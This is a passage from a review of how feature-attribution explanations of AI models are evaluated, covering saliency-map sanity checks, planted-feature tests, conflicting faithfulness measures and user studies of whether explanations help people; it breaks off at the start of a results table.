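Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture even when every weight was random. Selvaraju and colleagues had combined this method with Grad-CAM to bring out the tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears, and the combination failed the weight test too. So the stripes in such a picture are not evidence that the network used them. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model.

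With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. The method roughly multiplies each gradient by the brightness of the pixel, so bright pixels stand out whatever the gradient is.

Later work found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on how researchers set up the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object and trained different networks to recognise different objects in them. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. A likely reason the setup matters is that when a picture shows a single object on a plain background, a heatmap has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything.

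The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a model's built-in heatmaps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 would mean identical proportions. The heatmaps look like a clear failure by that measure, but the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a method whose pixel rankings hardly changed when the last three layers became random (a rank correlation of about 1.00), although a measure of visual similarity fell to around 0.5.

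Even a clear pass is weak evidence. It shows that the heatmap depends on what the network learned, but the heatmap could still highlight the wrong part of the picture.

### Planted features

To find out whether a method highlights the right part of an input, researchers have to know which part the model uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues made sure they knew by letting only one feature predict the label. They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and assigned the labels at random, so the bird no longer helped to predict the label. They then altered every picture with a positive label in one way, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours, and left the negative pictures unchanged. A network that labels new pictures almost perfectly must be using the alteration.

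Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks like this, and 70 of them were right on more than 95% of new pictures. For these 70, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the area where the alteration could appear. SHAP did better than plain gradients, smoothed gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, but it put an average of 69% of the attribution in an area that covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would have put 40% there.

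The methods often detected a watermark's influence better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can label a picture negative because a corner has no watermark, and a faithful heatmap would then have to highlight an empty corner. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, but developers most need help with the faint ones.

The same researchers tested attention weights on beer reviews. They again assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. The model predicted the labels correctly more than 97% of the time, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. People who assumed that heavily weighted words mattered most would have learned almost nothing about this model. The articles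 probably received little attention because an earlier layer had already mixed information from neighbouring words, so a large weight on "beer" could have carried information about the "the" in front of it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before using it on their real model, by training a similar model that is certain to rely on a known feature and checking whether the method finds that feature.

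More recent tests apply the idea to language models. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage puts the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model that would otherwise answer "Newport" answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that word. Across five language models, Integrated Gradients and attention weights did badly in most situations. The best of the four methods, which Sun and colleagues based on research into the parts of models that process such passages, became less accurate as the text grew longer. When there were two passages, some methods tended to favour the earlier one and others the later one.

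*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found a problem with absent text. It used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit, and tested whether SHAP scores picked out the features inside a language model that the edit had affected. When the edit inserted text, an affected feature outranked a randomly chosen one about 79% of the time. When it removed text, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance.

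Planted features are simpler than most of what models learn. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests methods in entirely synthetic settings, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive beside real data and networks. A watermark is one reliable signal, whereas a lender's model may combine many weak ones. Failure on a planted feature is a good reason to distrust a method, but success is weaker evidence that the method will work on the lender's model.

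### How often methods disagree

Nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary model's output, so data scientists often run several explanation methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always compared methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

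Krishna and colleagues defined several measures of agreement. Suppose LIME ranks an applicant's three most important facts as debt, credit history and postcode, and SHAP ranks them as credit history, debt and postcode. The lists contain the same facts, so their feature agreement is 1. Only the postcode has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3.

They compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network that classified criminal defendants by seven facts about them, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about German loan applicants, who were each described by 20 facts. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large regions, while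 two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because LIME and SHAP measure different things and can both be correct while ranking the facts differently. It becomes harmful when people treat either ranking as the list of what mattered most. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

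A method that differs from all the others deserves suspicion, though agreement doesn't prove that methods are right, since they may share a flaw. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two kinds of language model on random strings of words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over thousands of strings no position should have received more attribution than another. Several methods still gave more attribution to certain positions, and the plain gradient often did so most strongly. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the rest also had the strongest bias towards certain positions.

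Kamp and colleagues also checked whether two standard measures of faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, would reveal the problem with the plain gradient. On the strings they tested, both measures were close to zero for all six methods. The models had learned nothing, so removing words hardly affected their outputs, whichever words a method had picked.

### Three measures and their contradictions

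Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare these two measures with a third called infidelity. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the output that needs explaining, such as a refusal. Let *R* be the set of features that an explanation picks out, $x^{R}$ the input with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with those features removed. Then

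$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures how much the score drops when the model is given only the chosen features. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those features are removed, so it should be high.

Infidelity applies to a full list of attribution scores φ. Someone changes the input by a random amount *I*, uses the scores to predict the effect, and compares the prediction with what the model does:

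$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^{2}\Bigr]$$

The term $\phi^{\top}I$ is the predicted drop, the sum of each score times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction, so lower is better.

The two lenders from the earlier example show why these measures can conflict. Suppose an explanation for the applicant with high debt and a short history picks out only the debt. In effect, sufficiency tests whether the debt was enough for the refusal, and comprehensiveness tests whether the refusal depended on it. With the AND lender, the output falls from 1 to 0 if we keep only the debt, and also if we remove only the debt. Both measures are therefore 1, which is the worst possible result on sufficiency and the best on comprehensiveness. With the OR lender, the output stays at 1 in both cases, so both measures are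 0, which is the best possible result on sufficiency and the worst on comprehensiveness.

Infidelity does not distinguish the AND lender from the OR lender. If the test removes one fact at a time, SHAP's score of 0.5 for each fact predicts a drop of 0.5. The real drop is 1 for the AND lender and 0 for the OR lender, so the squared error is 0.25 for both.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses one model with four yes-or-no features. The tables below give these features invented names, and features that are not kept take the values of a baseline applicant.

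| Facts kept | Score for refusal |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except debt | 8 |
| All except credit history | 17 |
| All except postcode | 18 |
| All except income | 19 |
| Debt and credit history only | 1 |
| Credit history and postcode only | 7 |
| Postcode and income only | 6 |
| Debt and income only | 5 |

Three explanations give different scores to debt, credit history, postcode and income, in that order. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two facts with the highest scores.

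| Explanation | Scores | Two highest | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Debt, history | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | History, postcode | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Postcode, income | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For explanation A, keeping only debt and history leaves a score of 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Removing them leaves a score of 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. A is the best explanation by infidelity, B by sufficiency and C by comprehensiveness, so none of them beats another on all three measures.

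A's perfect infidelity score depends on the test changing one fact at a time. If the postcode and income both change, the model's score falls by 19, but A's scores predict a fall of 2 + 1 = 3. A could therefore do badly on a test that changes two facts at once.

Better test procedures can correct some problems with these measures. If someone removes most of the words from a sentence, the remaining fragment is unlike anything in the model's training, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes and the model's training covered changes of that kind. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the test removing more information when it uses some methods' scores than when it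 uses others'. But neither correction would resolve the contradiction between A, B and C, because every number in their table is exact.

Measures for other kinds of explanation also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to language models' written explanations. On one set of questions, the tests disagreed in 48% of cases, averaged over four models, which is about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

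### What a measure leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

where *e* is the explanation, ν generates the comparisons ω, ℓ assesses each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, including the following five.

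| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered copies of the input | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Copies with a random group of features replaced | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the group's scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | One copy without the chosen features | Size of the drop | None needed |
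| Sufficiency | One copy with only the chosen features | How much of the score remains | None needed |
| Insertion | Copies that regain features in order of rank | The score of each copy | Mean |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare predicted changes in the model's output with actual changes, but doubling every attribution score usually changes the infidelity and never changes the correlation.

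Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures of faithfulness might disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might be measuring one agreed quantity with different errors, or they might share a general idea and fill in its details differently. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third explanation. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can judge the accuracy of a list of highlighted facts before deciding what the list is supposed to show about the model. It could mean that the refusal depended on those facts or that those facts were enough to produce it. This fits Rizzo and colleagues' distinction between evidence and interpretation.

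Their case is a little circular, because the framework admits only measures based on the model's outputs for the original input and for altered ones, and such measures were bound to share a standard. The restriction also means that two networks with the same output for every possible input would get the same scores on all eight measures, even if they worked differently inside. That difference matters to Jacovi and Goldberg, who define faithfulness by the process that led to the output.

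Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a particular setting can justify a choice of how to measure faithfulness, through the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purposes it serves. In their case study, the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants, these considerations settle some choices but not others. Different users also need different measures. A developer who suspects that a reference number alone can trigger a refusal needs something like sufficiency, while an applicant who wants to know whether the refusal depended on the debt needs something like comprehensiveness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise holds that no single measure is enough for all tasks.

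This flexibility means a lender could try all eight measures and publish the most flattering result. Choosing the measure before seeing the results would guard against this, and Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify their choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a checklist for such reports. Its short example for a credit-risk model states which output the scores explain and describes the 1,000 reference cases used as a baseline. It includes a warning that the scores understate the joint effect of income and debt ratio because the two are correlated. It also gives an infidelity of 0.012 under small random changes to the input. An applicant thinking of halving a debt could infer little from that figure, because the test didn't include changes that large.

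### Testing the interpretation

A measure of faithfulness depends on an interpretation of the explanation. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, propose stating that interpretation explicitly and testing it. They start from a well-known pair of heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" highlights the snout and a paw, which seems sensible, but the heatmap for "transverse flute" highlights almost the same places. A viewer who saw only the first might conclude that the network recognised a husky's face.

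In one proposed test, someone writes down what the highlighted region is supposed to mean, such as "the explanation highlights the animal's tail", and then asks two questions.

- Whenever the method gives a similar explanation, does it highlight a tail?
- Whenever the picture has a tail to highlight, does the method give a similar explanation?

If similar heatmaps turn up on pictures where the bright region is a branch or a rope, the answer to the first question is no, and "tail" is the wrong word for what the heatmap picks out. If many pictures with tails produce quite different heatmaps, the answer to the second question is no. The label doesn't always have to be "dog", since a panther's tail counts too. When both answers are yes, there is a **semantic match** between the explanation and the way people understand it.

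Cinà and colleagues think the problem mainly affects data such as images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself and people have to recognise a pattern. In patient records, a score attached to systolic blood pressure is clearly about systolic blood pressure, so they conclude that attribution methods can still be useful for this kind of data without the test.

This is right about what the score is attached to, but the score also needs interpreting. The two lenders use tabular data with perfectly clear features, and the printout "debt 0.5, history 0.5" is still ambiguous. The two questions are a good test of an interpretation such as "each fact was necessary for the refusal". This interpretation passes for the AND lender, because only applicants with both problems get this printout, and they are the only ones for whom both facts were necessary. It fails the first question for the OR lender,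 because applicants with both problems get the same printout although neither fact was necessary. Either lender could quickly run this check on its own model.

The test for images is still only a sketch. Cinà and colleagues report no results, and anyone using it must decide how similar two heatmaps have to be and find enough pictures of the right kind. They also point out that a semantic match does not guarantee faithfulness. An edge detector would easily pass the test if the interpretation were "this marks the animal's outline", and it would take a sanity check to show that its output does not depend on the model.

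All of these tests leave out the person who receives the explanation. Researchers choose the interpretation and check it against the model, but a doctor or a loan applicant may read the same output differently. Cinà and colleagues accept that a semantic match depends on the user, since people with the right background may interpret an explanation correctly when others do not. Researchers have to run experiments with people to learn which interpretation people adopt and whether a more faithful explanation helps them.

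## Experiments on what people learn from explanations

A faithful explanation helps someone only if that person draws the right conclusion from it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an explanation describes the model accurately from whether seeing it helps a person understand the model better. Faithfulness measures assess only the first. Baer and colleagues set the accuracy of explanations at known levels, which let them study what people learned from them.

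### An experiment with known levels of correctness

The 200 participants looked at jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. A coloured overlay marked the part of the curve that supposedly mattered most to the AI. There was no real AI. The researchers had made each curve by adding a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) to a random line whose own ups and downs were about as large. The added feature took up 15% of the curve and could be anywhere, so it was hard to find without the overlay. Even a perfect overlay showed only where the feature was, so participants had to work out from the curve underneath that peaks and valleys were what counted.

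Each participant saw overlays of only one quality level. In the group with the best overlays, the overlay covered the feature exactly. In the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch next to it. The overlays otherwise looked alike. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Predicting a model's outputs is called **forward simulation**, and researchers use it to measure understanding. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

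| Overlay covering the feature | Participants | Average accuracy on the test | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the true difference could be anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while going from 70% to 55% lowered it by only 1.9. For that second step, Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They conclude that there is probably a threshold between 100% and 70% below which further errors in the explanation make little difference.

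Accuracy may have levelled off at the bottom simply because it could hardly fall further. At 70%, the average was only 4.4 points above guessing. A steady decline that stopped at chance would produce much the same four averages.

The individual scores are better evidence for a threshold. With perfect overlays, participants fell into two clusters. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Worse overlays therefore reduced the number of people who learned the task, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

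The practice rounds suggest why. Only the group with perfect overlays rose reliably above chance during practice, which it did by the seventh curve. Someone who already knew to look for a peak could probably recognise one even if the overlay covered only 70% of it, so the lower groups may have failed mainly because they never learned the rule. Teaching people with perfect overlays and then testing them with shifted ones would show whether this is right.

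SHAP's average of 69% in Zhou and colleagues' tests is not comparable to the 70% group on this scale, because those tests measured how scores were spread over a whole photograph, not how far a single marked block had moved. Baer and colleagues say it is unclear where current methods would fall on the scale.

### Right predictions from the wrong rule

The perfect overlays marked exactly the right place, so the first link could not be improved, but 28 of 51 people still scored below 80%. Their difficulty was with the second link, and improving faithfulness could not have helped them.

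Some participants who predicted well could not state the rule. After the test, Baer and colleagues asked everyone what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers who saw perfect overlays, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. An abstract pattern is hard to put into words, so some of the other 11 may have understood more than they could say. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes with certain classes without understanding the rule.

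This is a problem for anyone who treats successful prediction as proof of understanding, or who agrees with Zerilli that an explanation is often good enough if it makes a system predictable. A loan officer might correctly predict nine refusals out of ten while believing that the model uses income, when it uses debt. Low income and heavy debt usually go together, so the officer's mistake would show only with an applicant who has a high income and heavy debts, and that applicant may be the one who most needs a correct explanation.

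Across all four groups, 23 people described only the overlay, writing for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas". In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, they had the evidence but no interpretation of it.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with perfect overlays, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% of the two groups that did little better than guessing. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the overlays were perfect, and in most cases hardly at all when they were not. Users therefore can't rely on feeling confused to warn them that an explanation is bad.

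*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment. Fifty people looked at heatmaps from networks for which the researchers knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more. Participants chose the right concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

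Ratings can also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) made short texts from SHAP scores, some of them from a model restricted to features that people find easy to understand. Participants who saw two texts side by side preferred those from the restricted model more often than chance, but participants who rated texts one at a time did not rate them significantly higher.

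Baer and colleagues did not test a group without overlays, so their experiment can't show how much a perfect overlay helps compared with no overlay, or whether the shifted overlays misled people or just didn't help them.

### Faithfulness scores and human performance

Earlier researchers had compared real explanation methods to check whether those that scored best on automatic measures were also the most useful to people. For the largest of these experiments, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied pictures along with a network's classifications and, in most groups, heatmaps from one of six methods. They then predicted how the network would classify new pictures, which were shown without heatmaps so that a heatmap could not give away the answer. In two of the three tasks, about half of the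 network's classifications were wrong, so people could not succeed simply by recognising the animal.

The heatmaps helped in two tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by relying on the background. After three rounds of practice, people who had seen Grad-CAM's heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. In the second, heatmaps helped people work out how a network distinguished two families of leaves. But none of the six methods helped with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

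Faithfulness scores did not explain these differences. Some of the methods that scored best on a measure similar to comprehensiveness were among the least useful to people in the two tasks where heatmaps helped.

They favour the explanation that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. If the network recognises a wolf by the snow in the background, highlighting the snow is enough. But if it distinguishes two foxes by their ears, people can't tell from highlighted ears whether shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, heatmaps were less useful where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the experiment with the curves, where people still had to discover the peaks and valleys themselves even with a perfect overlay.

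In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants saw a picture, the AI's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap or three similar pictures from the AI's training data. One type of heatmap came from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object in any picture without taking the AI into account.

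| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These figures include pictures that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the AI. On the everyday pictures, people judged the AI about as well with a heatmap unrelated to the AI as with Grad-CAM. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that users' good decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful. On the dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the AI's label, than with no explanation.

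Nguyen and colleagues also found that none of three common automatic scores predicted how well people did, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. These scores measure whether a heatmap overlaps with a box people drew around the object. That tests agreement with human expectations, not faithfulness, so the scores' failure to predict people's performance doesn't count against faithfulness measures.

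Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared automatic scores, participants' ratings and task performance in one experiment. Their 166 participants, recruited as graduates in information or communication technology, used heatmaps to estimate how accurate an image classifier was. Grad-CAM helped them most, although guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores. Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. Guided backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight test, may have scored well partly because some of the automatic measures give higher scores to concise or stable heatmaps.

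None of these comparisons isolates faithfulness, because heatmaps from different methods also differ in colour, sharpness and clutter. The artificial overlays were designed to differ only in position for this reason. Other experiments have tested incorrect explanations. Baer and colleagues describe one by Morrison and colleagues in which people classified birds with an AI's help, and incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, especially if they were not experts. Spitzer and colleagues found the same for architectural styles, and their participants also did worse when they later worked alone. So a bad explanation can leave people with false beliefs that persist after they stop using the tool. But participants' accuracy in classifying birds or buildings does not show what they understood about the model.

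### When explanations help

The most systematic evidence is in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), which reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps. Heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but they often had no effect or even made it worse. They helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting what it would do, than when it was about the image itself. They usually helped with tasks about the AI only when the AI was wrong, and with tasks about the image only when the AI was right.

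That pattern makes sense if a heatmap mainly draws attention to a place in the image. When the AI is wrong, a bright patch on the snow gives someone studying the AI a clue to its mistake. Someone trying to identify the animal gets more help from a bright patch on the animal, which is more likely when the AI is right. The pattern also fits the observation that developers looking for faults get the most from these methods.

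Some studies outside image classification report clearer gains. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by using earlier trials to choose the next one. Explanations improved their performance, understanding and trust without making the task feel harder, and the format made no difference.

Examples have also done well compared with highlights. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the three similar pictures gave the best results on everyday objects. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for human participants, describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text. In both, showing non-experts similar past cases was the only kind of explanation that improved their decisions. A likely reason is that people can compare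 two cases using what they already know, but have to learn how to read an attribution score. However, the similar pictures did not help people who could not tell the dog breeds apart.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes several studies in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance. It also cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that results for trust, usability, understanding and performance were often inconsistent. A lender who reads that "explanations help users" therefore needs to know which users were studied, what task they did, and what the explanations were compared with.

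### Following the AI's advice

Many experiments measure reliance instead of understanding. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) define reliance as the behaviour of following advice and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. Reliance also differs from understanding. Someone who knows only that a model has a good record can sensibly follow it, and someone who understands it well can still defer to it too often. Reliance is **appropriate** when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

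In one experiment, people read 16 hotel reviews and decided which were genuine and which were fakes written for pay. According to *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), earlier research found that people classify at most 62% of such reviews correctly, while a simple model gets about 87% right. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's, and could change their minds. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw words highlighted by LIME.

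| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong and they were right | 28.1% | 30.6% |

The last two rows show how well people distinguished good advice from bad. Without highlights, they barely did, switching about as often when they should have kept their own answer as when they should have changed it. With highlights, they took good advice more often, a difference that just reached statistical significance, while the small rise in mistaken switches could easily be chance. Advice lowered accuracy by 1.6 points without highlights and raised it by 2.5 points with them, a significant difference. LIME's highlights therefore helped a little, but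 final accuracy with them was 56.3%, not significantly better than what people achieved alone.

The model was right about 86% of reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues deliberately chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 50%. Buijsman is therefore mistaken to cite the 53.9% as evidence that people gained nothing from an AI with 86% accuracy. The 53.9% also comes from the group that received no explanations. The experiment tested whether people could tell good advice from bad, so it cannot show how much people lose by ignoring an adviser that is usually right.

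Another study he describes gives better support for his broader point that a more accurate AI does not guarantee better decisions. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time and made fewer clicks, so they seem to have stopped checking.

An explanation could make this worse if people take it as a general sign of competence. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies that tested feature-importance explanations of single predictions. The explanations made reliance more appropriate in two studies and less appropriate in two, and had no effect in one.

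Recent experiments with explanations in words are not much more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but did not measurably help people tell correct advice from incorrect. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations from language models made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

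People can check both sources and contradictions. Relatedly, Sun found that people who used an AI's explanations more in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. The study can't show which came first, since sceptical people may be more inclined to look at the evidence.

People deciding whether to follow an AI's advice may get more from a plain statement of how often the AI is right than from an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment with hotel reviews and finds that stating the AI's accuracy helped people more than heatmaps did. A heatmap does not show how often the AI's recommendations are correct. For the loan officer who wonders whether 0.62 is a sound estimate, the model's record with similar applicants might be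 more useful than the four SHAP scores, though it would not help the officer explain the refusal to the applicant.

### From online tasks to clinics and banks

Most of these participants were new to the task and worked online for a short time and little pay. The median participant in the experiment with the curves finished in just over 12 minutes, and the people judging hotel reviews earned an extra 12 cents for each correct answer. Such experiments can show that something goes wrong even in simple conditions, but not how often it would go wrong in a hospital or a bank.

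Professional knowledge could help or hinder people when they interpret explanations. Baer and colleagues chose meaningless curves so that nobody could use prior knowledge, whereas people who knew about X-rays could see from the heatmaps that the COVID-19 networks were relying on the wrong thing. But a professional may also fill in a plausible story around a misleading explanation. Experience did not protect Dell'Acqua's recruiters either, as the more experienced ones did better with the less accurate AI and worse with the more accurate one. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small test with AI researchers who knew Grad-CAM well but were not necessarily experts on what the pictures showed. Five of them averaged 68% with Grad-CAM, while six others averaged 77% with similar pictures.

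The simulated AI in the experiment with the curves was also never wrong, so a correct explanation was true of both the AI and the task. In practice, a heatmap may faithfully show that a model relies on something irrelevant to the task, and a doctor then has to decide whether the model or the heatmap is at fault. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation independently, which would show whether people can tell a faulty model from a faulty explanation.

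Medical research has often measured outcomes other than reliance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 27 studies that measured whether people found explanations useful for their goals, 23 that measured how well people performed the task, and only two that measured reliance.

These experiments resemble the situation of applicants and patients even less. A refused applicant receives one explanation of one decision, with no practice cases or feedback, and has no reason to predict what the model will do with 20 other people. The applicant wants to know whether to pay off the debt, wait or complain. Researchers could test whether an explanation helps with that by giving it to people in the applicant's position, asking what they would change, and running the model with those changes.

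## Turning attributions into sentences and asking models to explain themselves

A lender can have a language model turn the attribution scores into a letter instead of sending the applicant a list of scores. The letter will be easier to read, but writing it requires interpreting the scores. The AND lender and the OR lender had the same SHAP scores, 0.5 for debt and 0.5 for credit history. A language model given only these scores might write, "Either of these problems would have been enough for a refusal." That is true of the OR lender but false of the AND lender, and the scores don't show which lender made the decision.

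Faithfulness is distinct from two other properties of such a text. A text is fluent if it reads well, and predictive if it helps someone work out what the model will do in other cases. The sentence about the two problems is equally fluent in both letters, but in the AND lender's letter it is unfaithful, and a reader who relied on it would wrongly predict the outcome for everyone with only one problem. A text can also be predictive without being faithful, as with the loan officer's belief that the model uses income when it really uses debt.

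### Predicting answers from different explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much several kinds of explanation help predict a model's answers. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from a reading test, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage. Three small open-weight models, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, answered both questions in each pair. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question, once after seeing the first question and the model's answer to it, and once after also seeing an explanation of that answer.

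Some explanations came from a version of SHAP for text, which scored the passage's sentences and then the words in the highest-scoring sentence. A fixed template introduced the result with "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". For comparison, GPT-4o mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence. The models also explained themselves, either after answering or by reasoning step by step beforehand. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

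| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
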